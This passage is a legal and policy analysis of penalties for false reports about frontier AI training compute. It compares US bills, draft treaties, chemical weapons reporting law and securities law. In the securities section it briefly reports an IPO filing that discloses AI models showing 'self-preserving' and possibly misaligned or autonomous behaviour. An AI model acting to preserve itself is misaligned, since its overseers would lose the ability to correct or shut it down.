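The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would create a federal system of safety reports, audits and emergency orders for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

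Unlike the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill would punish certain false reports directly. The required mental state differs from one document to another.

| False statement | What the government must show | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|
| By a developer, in the report it publishes when it releases a model | The developer knowingly made an inaccurate statement or conveyed a false impression | $1 million per violation per day |
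| By a large developer, in its registration | The information was false | $10,000 per day |
| By a very large developer, in its response to an outside assessment | A material misrepresentation or omission | $1 million per violation per day |
| By an outside assessor | A material misrepresentation or omission that the assessor knew about | Loss of licence; no specified fine |

The federal rule for release reports covers only inaccuracies the developer knew about, but they need not be material, so even a small one could count. California's SB 53 requires a material falsehood but not proof that the developer knew of it. The federal rule also covers half-truths, because it forbids conveying a false impression. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception adds little protection, because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely make it in good faith.

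None of these documents has to state training compute. The release report covers matters such as intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The registration asks for the same kind of company details as New York's disclosure statement. Large developers could not develop a frontier model without registering. The bill gives officials power over the registration's form, but no express power to add questions about planned training runs. A developer could therefore register truthfully and then hide 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning without making a false statement in any required document.

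The hidden compute could still create liability if it took the total above 10^26. The developer would then have to publish a release report when it deployed the model, and each day without one could count as a separate violation. After 100 days the maximum penalty would be $100 million. It is less clear whether penalties keep growing after a developer publishes a false report. The government would argue that the violation continues for as long as the report stays online. The developer would respond that the bill prohibits making a false statement, that it made one only once, and that it therefore owes at most $1 million.

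The bill defines "very large" developers as those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They would face closer scrutiny from a licensed outside assessor with access to their staff and unredacted records. Refusing access would bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. The assessor would report to the government at least every six months, and the developer would then file its own account of the findings and the assessor's opinion of its planned fixes. Officials could compare the two. If the assessor later found that the developer's account had become inaccurate or was materially misleading, it would have to notify the government within seven days.

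The assessor's lead partner must sign a certificate that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer's executives don't have to sign anything similar, although they usually know more about the company's plans. A moratorium could also require a certificate with the same wording from the developer.

Individuals could go to prison only for violating an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict training if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone bound by the order who violated it could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who wilfully violated it, or directed someone else to, could receive up to ten years in prison.

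An order could also allow training to continue only with certain safeguards, such as keeping the model off the internet. If an executive told the department that a model had no internet access when she knew it did, the offence under the bill would be continuing the training without the required safeguard. The false assurance would be strong evidence that she acted wilfully, and prosecutors could charge it separately under the general false statements law.

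The bill would block state requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office identifies SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill would block. Federal penalties would often be larger than state ones, but the bill's rule on release reports would not cover the misleading blog posts that SB 53 covers. States could still use general consumer protection law, as California does in its suit against OpenAI.

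### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a superintelligence ban that would go much further. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that outperforms humans across most cognitive tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced AI. The developer that declared 8 × 10^25 operations would exceed the pause threshold even if its declaration were true.

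The penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the bans, according to Sen. Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business. Barrett reports that companies could also have to surrender their technology for destruction.

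The sponsors' account of these penalties doesn't mention false reporting as a separate offence, but some lies would probably fall under "circumvent". A developer that declares 8 × 10^24 operations while planning 1.2 × 10^25 is using the false figure to get around the pause, and prosecutors might charge an attempt before training passes the threshold. A developer that gives a false location for its chips but always intends to stop at 9 × 10^24 has misled the authority without planning a banned run, and a court might not treat that as circumvention.

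The prison sentences would apply to certain company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). That could include an executive who chose not to ask about signs of an illegal training run. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same executive would go to prison only for wilfully breaching an emergency order.

Barrett reports that regulators would have full access to chartered companies' systems, staff and facilities. They could therefore compare a declaration with the records of what the chips did. But if dissolution and long prison terms were the only sanctions, they would be too severe for minor misreporting. A prosecutor is unlikely to seek to dissolve a company for leaving one data centre out of its declaration. A separate civil penalty for false or incomplete declarations would give the department a sanction it could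 realistically use.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have to be reintroduced in January if Congress did not pass it before then.

### Draft treaties

Treaties normally create duties for governments, so a company or engineer that breaks a treaty's limits usually faces punishment only under national law. The published draft treaties focus on what to prohibit and how to detect violations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute, negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban, and protection for whistleblowers. The main provisions it lists do not include penalties for false declarations. Whistleblower protection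 could still help expose false declarations, since employees are often the only people outside management who know about them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training of existing models above 10^23, and would monitor training from 10^22. Governments would have to stop companies from breaking either ban. In the monitored range, a developer may train as long as the treaty's technical body receives an accurate report.

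Suppose a developer tells its government that a training run will use 3 × 10^23 operations. The government passes this on in good faith, but the run uses 9 × 10^23. The run is still below the 10^24 limit, so a national law that criminalises only prohibited training would not cover the lie. But the technical body would use these reports to follow trends in AI development and adjust the limits. If several developers understated their compute, the body might set the limits too high.

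A national law would therefore need to make misreporting an offence whether or not the training run was illegal. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model, since it requires its members to pass criminal laws to carry it out. An AI treaty would also have to distinguish a deceived government from one that helped with the deception. The developer is the obvious target if the government was deceived, but a government that helped has itself broken the treaty and may have no interest in prosecuting anyone.

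The low monitoring threshold could bring many more people under such a law. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a number within reach of a university laboratory, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Other treaty proposals also tend to set lower thresholds than existing laws, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would be hard to justify imprisoning someone in a small research group for a careless arithmetic error. A treaty could call for states to reserve criminal penalties for knowing or reckless misreporting and use modest civil penalties for negligence.

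Some proposals limit hardware as well as training runs, which would make false statements about chips more serious. Two of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would cap processing speed at 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^19. Under the stricter limit they could be illegal before training began, but a developer that declared only 10,000 of them would appear to comply.

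Technical controls could reduce this reliance on declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine technical and regulatory measures to prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold. If such controls worked, a developer would gain little by understating the size of its run, because it could not train past the threshold. But a moratorium that exempted medical research would still depend on the developer's statement of purpose, which regulators could not verify from the number of operations alone.

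## How do Chemical Weapons Convention laws punish misreporting?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also requires governments to collect declarations from private chemical plants, because many weapons ingredients have ordinary uses. National laws punish plants that don't report. In the United States, a company that wilfully fails to file faces a civil penalty of at most $9,624, and a person who knowingly fails to file can go to prison for up to a year. Making a chemical weapon can bring a life sentence. Unlike the US statute, the UK's expressly makes filing a false report an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison.

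### From the plant to the treaty organisation

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a chemical weapon of the First World War that industry now uses in large quantities to make plastics.

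The US *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* requires anyone who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical subject to the treaty, or "proposes to" do so, to keep records and submit reports. Private plants report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which first issued detailed rules in December 1999, according to its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). The State Department acts as the "national authority", the contact point that Article VII of the Convention requires every member to have. The US government then makes its own declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check it.

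At a Schedule 1 plant, inspectors verify that the company declared its quantities correctly and diverted nothing to another use. At other plants, they check that the company's activities match its declarations. An owner can refuse entry for any reason, and the government must then get a warrant. Inspectors can make no more than one routine visit a year to most plants, and no more than 20 a year in total to the country's plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals or unlisted organic ones.

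The inspection rules in the US act implementing the Convention would work badly for AI. Unless the Convention requires otherwise, the act keeps inspectors away from research, financial and personnel data. A developer would argue that its training logs are research data and its budget is financial data, and these records could expose hidden fine-tuning. The president can also refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and a government might be tempted to use that exception for its leading AI laboratory.

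Article VII also requires each member to prohibit people and companies from doing anything the Convention prohibits states from doing, and to pass criminal laws for this purpose. That clause mainly covers weapons. Members must also take the measures needed to carry out their other obligations, including accurate declarations, but the treaty doesn't specify an offence or a penalty for a plant that misreports. An AI treaty that copied Article VII could therefore lead to prison sentences for illegal training runs in every member state, but penalties for false declarations that vary widely between members, so it would need a separate clause on misreporting.

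### US penalties for a missing report

The U.S. Code sets two caps on civil penalties. A person who wilfully refuses or obstructs an inspection owes up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A person who wilfully fails to keep a record or submit a report owes up to $5,000 per violation, and days are not counted separately. Inflation adjustments have raised these caps to $48,119 and $9,624 as of August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*.

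A plant that turns inspectors away for 100 days could therefore owe $4.8 million, while one that deliberately files a report 100 days late could owe $9,624. This makes some sense if inspections reliably reveal what the reports left out. But a plant that admits inspectors and withholds a record may face only the lower cap, unless the government can show that the plant impeded the inspection. Physical samples are better protected, because the eCFR's *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999) lets the government treat a refusal to provide one as an inspection violation.

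The reporting penalty of $9,624 would be negligible for a frontier developer. If each of the 20,000 chips in the earlier example rents for $2 an hour, that amount would rent them all for about 14 minutes, compared with the 44 days the hidden fine-tuning took.

The act also requires wilfulness, even for civil penalties. A company that miscounts its chemicals through carelessness owes no penalty, whereas the EU can fine an AI developer for a negligent error. US courts often read "wilfully" in civil statutes to include recklessness, so a manager who avoided asking questions might still be liable.

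Commerce investigates these cases and may send the company a letter of intent to charge, which opens settlement talks. The State Department issues the formal notice. The company has 15 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch. The judge must consider the company's culpability, ability to pay, past violations and any internal compliance programme. However, a 2024 Supreme Court decision limits the penalties agencies can impose without a jury.

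Anyone who knowingly breaks the same rules can also be prosecuted and imprisoned for up to one year. General sentencing law caps the fine for an offence of this grade at $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for a company, or at twice the gain from the offence if that is higher. The gain-based cap could matter in an AI case, though a gain such as a few months' lead over a competitor is hard to prove.

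The U.S. Congress also let courts order a company to comply with the act, including by filing a missing report. Such an order may be more useful than the fine to a regulator that mainly wants the information.

A government official who wilfully leaks confidential information from these reports faces up to five years in prison, while a company manager who knowingly withholds a report faces up to one year. Congress evidently took the industry's trade secrets seriously. AI developers would want similar protection, and a declaration law could provide it without making the penalty for withholding a report so much lighter than the penalty for a leak.

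### Is a false report a missing report?

The act makes it unlawful to wilfully "fail or refuse" to submit "any report, notice, or other information" in accordance with the act or the regulations. This wording may not clearly cover a plant that submits a report but deliberately declares 300 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical when it made 900.

The government could argue that a report with a false figure isn't in accordance with the regulations, and that the plant failed to submit information about 600 tonnes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Web-DESI Certification Letter*, which companies sign to file online, would support the government's case, because in it the company agrees that each submission certifies that its information is true and complete and that it conforms to the regulations.

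The company would reply that failing to submit a report normally means not sending one. Courts tend to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and Congress could easily have added the word "false". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement* rules also favour the company. They define a report as any required declaration, report or advance notification, and their list of violations under the act covers obstructed inspections, missing records and missing reports, but not false reports.

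The government's argument is stronger for omissions than for false entries. A plant that leaves out a production line has withheld information the form required, which fits the statute's wording fairly well. It is less clear that the wording covers a plant that fills in every box with a wrong number, and no published decision appears to settle the question. Prosecutors would probably avoid the problem by charging the general federal crime of false statements instead.

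The government can prosecute a serious lie, but a small one may go unpunished. A prosecutor is unlikely to spend a year on a plant that understated its figures by 5%, and to impose a civil penalty the government has to win a doubtful argument about the word "submit". A law on training declarations could close this gap by penalising anyone who "fails to submit a declaration, or submits one that is false, misleading or incomplete".

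If a case went to court, the signature on the certification form would help to identify who lied. On the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Schedule 2 Declaration or Report Certification Form*, dated 2004, a named responsible official certifies that they have reviewed the documents and that the information is true and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. An official whom the engineers deceived can sign this form honestly, but not if they haven't read the attached documents, because the form also certifies the review. The handbook from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) still includes a certification form.

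When a company files online, the company itself certifies the declaration. Each authorised employee has a separate account, so investigators may be able to trace who submitted it, but that person may be a clerk. If a moratorium is meant to make a senior person answerable for the declaration, it would do better to require that person's signature however the developer files.

The act sets clear rules for measuring what must be declared, a problem that AI laws have left open. Nobody has to report a substance containing less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. Companies measure by weight or by volume, whichever gives the lower percentage. This is generous to industry, but it leaves little room for dispute. A firm with a 79% phosgene mixture has no duty to report it, so it can't be accused of hiding it.

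### When the notice is a condition of permission

The same regulations punish a missing import notice much more harshly. A company may import a Schedule 1 chemical only from a member of the Convention, for a permitted purpose such as medical research, and in a quantity justified by that purpose. The importer must also notify the Bureau at least 45 days in advance. An import that fails any of these conditions violates a separate law on emergency economic powers.

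The Bureau of Industry and Security lists a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine for wilful violations, which also applies to any officer, director or agent who knowingly takes part. However, Congress raised the limits in the underlying law to 20 years and $1 million in 2007, and the law now also covers people who aid and abet a violation. Because importing without a required notice is illegal, failing to file one can carry 20 times the prison term of failing to file an annual report.

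A moratorium exemption could work the same way. If the exemption is valid only when the developer's declaration is accurate, a developer that lies has no exemption, and its training run is illegal. The authority could then apply the penalties for illegal training instead of relying on a weaker reporting offence. The rule would have to be limited to material errors, because otherwise a wrong postcode would make an honest developer's run a serious crime.

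Anyone who knowingly makes, holds or uses a chemical weapon faces heavier penalties, with prison for any term of years, or life in prison or the death penalty if someone dies. The government can also seize the property involved. Under the act, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A false declaration may therefore be evidence of a weapons offence. The plant that hid 600 tonnes to avoid an inspection faces the reporting penalties, but if it hid them to supply a weapons programme, its managers could spend the rest of their lives in prison.

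Courts may resist when prosecutors apply such a severe law to lesser wrongs. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the weapons offence to cover a local assault. A law that set one very heavy penalty for everything connected with illegal AI training could meet the same resistance.

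### British and Australian law on false information

The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 punishes knowingly false answers more severely than failure to answer. Officials can serve a notice on anyone whose information the government needs for the Convention. A person who fails to answer without a reasonable excuse can be fined, while one who knowingly gives a false or misleading answer can be imprisoned for up to two years. If a company commits an offence, any director or manager who consented to or connived at it is also guilty.

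| Conduct | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting | Up to $9,624 if wilful; up to a year in prison if knowing | Fine, unless there is a reasonable excuse |
| Reporting falsely | No express offence in the 1998 act; up to five years under general law | Up to two years in prison |
| Making a chemical weapon | Any term of years; life or death penalty if someone dies | Up to life in prison |

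Both countries can punish a false declaration more severely than a missing one. This makes sense when the authority knows who should be reporting, since it will notice a missing form but may not notice a wrong number. It works less well when the authority doesn't know the facility exists. Under the British approach, the manager of a secret data centre would risk only a fine for not filing a form, but might go to prison for filing a false one. A training declaration law should therefore let courts imprison people for knowingly concealing a large facility, even if no one lied about it.

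The British approach also depends on a notice specifying what the company must answer. The UK government's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2013), explains each section of the declaration forms and lists the chemicals and amounts that companies must declare. A company with these instructions will find it harder to pass off a false answer as a misunderstanding.

Australia can punish misreporting under its general Criminal Code. Knowingly giving false or misleading information to a federal body carries up to 12 months in prison. The offence expressly covers misleading omissions, so it would apply to a developer that declares its pre-training accurately but leaves out its fine-tuning. It doesn't cover information that is misleading only in immaterial respects.

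India has useful rules for changes of plan. The *Declaration Scheme* of India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a plant that plans more activity than it declared to file a further declaration 15 days before starting. The plant must report other changes immediately, and at the latest within 30 days of the change or of learning about it. For AI, the first rule would require a developer to declare extra fine-tuning two weeks before it began, while the authority could still refuse it. The second would cover chips that turned out to run faster than forecast.

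### One published case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations* lists a single case, an order against Geomet Technologies dated 24 March 2011. It doesn't describe the conduct or give the penalty amount. The penalty caps were still $25,000 and $5,000 then, so the penalty can't have been large unless the case involved many violations or a long refusal to admit inspectors.

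The Bureau of Industry and Security has enforced other rules far more often. Compared with the Geomet order, it lists 96 cases between January 2007 and May 2025 under its antiboycott rules, which deal with US companies that support foreign boycotts. The bureau's *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011* records 47 completed administrative cases and $8.5 million in penalties across its programmes that year, an average of about $181,000 per case. At the $5,000 cap, a company would have had to miss 37 chemical reports to face a penalty that large.

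The public list may be incomplete. The Bureau says it keeps documents online for five years, although the list includes much older ones. The list would also omit prosecutions under the general false statements law and cases that officials closed with a phone call and a corrected form. But the Geomet order is numbered CWCR-1 and there is no CWCR-2, which suggests that formal cases are rare.

The record is equally consistent with chemical companies reporting honestly and with companies lying often but rarely being caught. Suppose 500 companies file each year. Officials would find one case a decade if one company lied in that time and they caught it, but also if five companies lied every year and they caught one lie in 50. Telling these situations apart requires an independent measure of how many declarations are false, such as the error rate in randomly chosen inspections.

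The US government has hardly used these penalties, so its enforcement record offers no evidence that they deter anyone. Even if chemical companies report honestly, that wouldn't tell us much about whether AI developers would. A plant that makes phosgene for plastics has little to gain from hiding it, since production is legal and declaring it mainly means paperwork and an occasional inspection. By contrast, an AI developer that told the truth under a moratorium might have to give up its next model.

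Many countries could not prosecute anyone for misreporting. Around 2020, more than 20 years after the Convention took effect, the OPCW counted roughly 120 of its 193 member states as having laws that covered all the basic measures it looks for, including criminal penalties. Gaps in national laws would do more damage to an AI treaty, because a chemical plant is expensive to move but a developer can rent computing power abroad within days. Members of an AI treaty could respond by restricting chip exports to countries that have not passed the necessary laws.

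### Syria's false declaration

National penalties don't help when the government itself lies. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW set up a special team in 2014 to examine it, and Syria amended it repeatedly as the team asked questions. Syria had, for instance, left out a plant for making ricin, a poison on Schedule 1. Inspectors also found traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had declared no such work. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues, and 19 were still open. One concerned a factory that Syria said had never produced chemical weapons. The team concluded that nerve agents had been made or loaded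 into munitions there.

The OPCW did not sanction Syria until seven and a half years after its false declaration. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. That July, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to resolve the open questions. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation.

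Losing its voting rights in The Hague was a weak penalty for a government that wanted to keep nerve agents, and it didn't make President Bashar al-Assad's government correct its declaration. Stronger measures depended on the UN Security Council, where in 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. An AI treaty could let members withhold something more valuable, such as access to advanced chips made in their countries, without a Security Council vote.

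Prosecuting the leaders is also difficult. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in November 2023 over the Ghouta attack, though not over the false declaration. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because he had been a serving head of state when the judges issued it.

The suspension still gave the OPCW some leverage over Assad's successors, because the 2021 decision allowed Syria to regain its rights once it met the OPCW's demands. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new foreign minister promised the Executive Council in March that Syria would destroy what remained of the programme. Inspectors then began visiting sites, collecting documents and interviewing people who had worked on the weapons. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected with the programme, several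 times the number Assad's government had declared.

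## How does securities law punish false corporate statements?

US securities law has a much longer enforcement record than the chemical weapons rules, and recent cases include companies that lied about AI. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies only to people who made false statements knowingly or recklessly. A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule, under which it can owe investors damages for an honest error in its registration statement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been subject to that rule since it went public in November 2026. But securities law protects investors, so it may not cover a lie told in confidence to a safety regulator.

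### What Rule 10b-5 requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, wrote Rule 10b-5 under a 1934 statute. The rule bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security, such as a share or bond. The SEC and prosecutors enforce the rule, and investors can sue under it.

Suppose a listed developer tells investors that its next model will take 8 × 10^25 operations, under a moratorium's limit of 10^26, while its own budget shows 1.1 × 10^26. The false figure is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors would care if the overrun could make the company lose its exemption, and with it the new model. They wouldn't care about the cost of the extra training. Renting the 20,000 chips in the earlier example for another 44 days at $2 an hour would cost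 about $42 million, while Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The speaker must also have intended to deceive or, according to the federal appeals courts, been reckless. A chief executive who had read the budget lied, but if her engineers hid it from her, investors may struggle to show that the company had a guilty state of mind. Investors must also set out facts that make such a state of mind at least as plausible as any innocent explanation, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. That is a serious obstacle when the best evidence is in the training logs.

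The lie must be connected to a securities transaction. A public statement that investors would be expected to rely on is normally enough, even if the company sold no shares that day. The rule also covers private companies that sell shares to venture capital funds.

Investors who sue must prove reliance and loss as well. For widely traded shares, courts presume that investors relied on the market price and that the price reflected the lie. To prove loss, investors usually show that the price fell when the truth came out. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, so it can act before anyone loses money. Illegal training may produce a better AI model and raise the developer's share price, in which case investors would have no loss to sue over until the developer is caught.

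### Stricter liability for companies going public

A company that sells shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought those shares sue if the statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they relied on the falsehood. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it made an honest mistake, though it can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the shares to fall.

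Directors, the executives who sign the statement, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable. They can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. A declaration law could divide liability in the same way. The developer would be liable for any material error, but its managers and an outside assessor would not be if they had checked the figures properly. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports 22 underwriters in Anthropic's offering. Each had a financial reason to check the company's claims.

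Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 (KJZZ, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026). It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and began trading on 19 November. If, hypothetically, such a statement contained a material falsehood about training and the shares fell to $63 when the truth came out, buyers who still held their shares could claim $20 per share, or $19.6 billion if they held the entire offering. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

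Many investors would recover less. Section 11 doesn't compensate anyone for paying more than the offering price. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and sold at that close would get nothing, because $97.17 is still above the $83 offering price. Investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court held in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. The Tech Portal reports that non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If those shares came from outside the registered offering, later buyers may be unable to prove that their own shares came from it.

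OpenAI does not yet face liability under Section 11, which applies only once a registration statement takes effect. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then ruled out listing that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). Rule 10b-5 already covers what OpenAI tells its private investors, who invested $122 billion in March 2026. SpaceX, which runs the Grok chatbot, listed in June, so it faces both Section 11 and Rule 10b-5.

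### Promises and warnings about training

A developer's public statements about training often concern the future or express an opinion, which makes them hard to call false. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A promise like this is fraudulent only if the speaker doesn't mean it when he makes it. If the company later abandoned the promise, investors would need evidence that it had never intended to keep it. Federal law also protects many forward-looking statements from private suits, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering.

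Warnings about risk are easier to test. According to International Business Times, Anthropic warns in its filing that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and also discloses that some have shown "self-preserving" behaviour. The second disclosure matters because some courts have held that a company misleads investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A developer that had already exceeded its declared compute would have the same problem if it warned only that it "may" do so.

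Public criticism doesn't establish securities fraud either. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the day before the listing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while retreating from earlier commitments. One of its complaints is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if safeguards were inadequate. Because Anthropic made that change publicly, investors would find it hard to argue that they couldn't have known about it when they bought shares.

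### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5(b) also bans leaving out a material fact needed to keep "the statements made" from being misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that the ban covers half-truths but not silence.

A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018, it announced a drop in contracted storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that SEC rules required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue, so staying silent about the cap was fraud.

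The Court unanimously disagreed. A company that breaks a duty to disclose has not necessarily made a misleading statement, and an investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. Moab warned that companies would gain broad immunity for fraudulent omissions, but the Court answered that investors can still sue over half-truths and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

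If a declaration law copied the wording of Rule 10b-5(b), a developer could reduce its risk of liability by disclosing less. A developer that declares its pre-training but omits scheduled fine-tuning has told a half-truth. One that leaves the whole compute section blank may have made no statement that the omission could make misleading, and one that files nothing has certainly made none.

Section 11 avoids this problem because it also applies when a registration statement omits a material fact that the law requires it to contain. A declaration law could combine both approaches by penalising anyone who "omits a fact that the form requires, or a fact needed to make the answers given not misleading". The first half covers questions left blank, and the second covers facts that the form's drafters did not think to ask about. The law would still need a separate offence for developers that file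 nothing.

The form could also require the signer to state that the declaration is complete. Any material omission would then make that statement false, even under a law modelled on Rule 10b-5(b). But the authority would still have to prove that the signer knew about the omission or was reckless, which a strict duty of completeness would not require.

Neither securities rule deals well with changes of plan. Section 11 tests the registration statement as of the date it takes effect, and courts disagree about when, if ever, Rule 10b-5 requires a company to update a statement that was true when made. A declaration law would therefore need an express duty to update.

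### Fines, prison and repayment

The SEC's largest fixed penalties are for fraud that caused substantial losses or created a significant risk of them. In court, the SEC can instead ask for a penalty equal to the defendant's gain. The table lists the penalty amounts the SEC set in January 2025.

| Sanction | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty, per violation | Up to $236,451 or the gain, whichever is higher | Up to $1,182,251 or the gain, whichever is higher |
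| Repayment of gains | Net profit from the violation | Net profit from the violation |
| Bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company | For a set period or for life | Not applicable |
| Criminal sentence for a wilful violation | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine | Fine of up to $25 million |

For a frontier developer, the penalty based on gain matters far more than the fixed amounts. If a lie about training raised the price of 100 million new shares by $5 each, the company would gain $500 million, more than 400 times the fixed cap for one violation. The SEC could also seek repayment of the profit. But it would have to show how much of the share price came from the lie.

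Investors can also recover damages from anyone who controls a company that breaks Rule 10b-5, unless that person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Some courts also require proof that the person took part in the fraud. At Anthropic, for example, those in control might include the seven co-founders and a separate trust. The Tech Portal reports that the founders have 50.1% of the vote through a jointly owned company and that the trust elects four of the seven directors. If such a company committed fraud, its founders could hardly deny that they had the power to control it, but those who knew nothing about the fraud would have a good defence.

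After a company lists, its chief executive must also certify its periodic reports to the SEC.

### Companies that lied about using AI

US authorities have punished several companies for exaggerating their use of AI. These cases concern whether a product used AI as claimed, not how a developer trained a frontier model.

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability and kept making false claims after admitting this to SEC examiners in 2021. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and falsely claimed to offer expert AI-driven forecasts. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged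 only the companies, and did so under the law governing investment advisers, parts of which require only negligence, rather than under Rule 10b-5.

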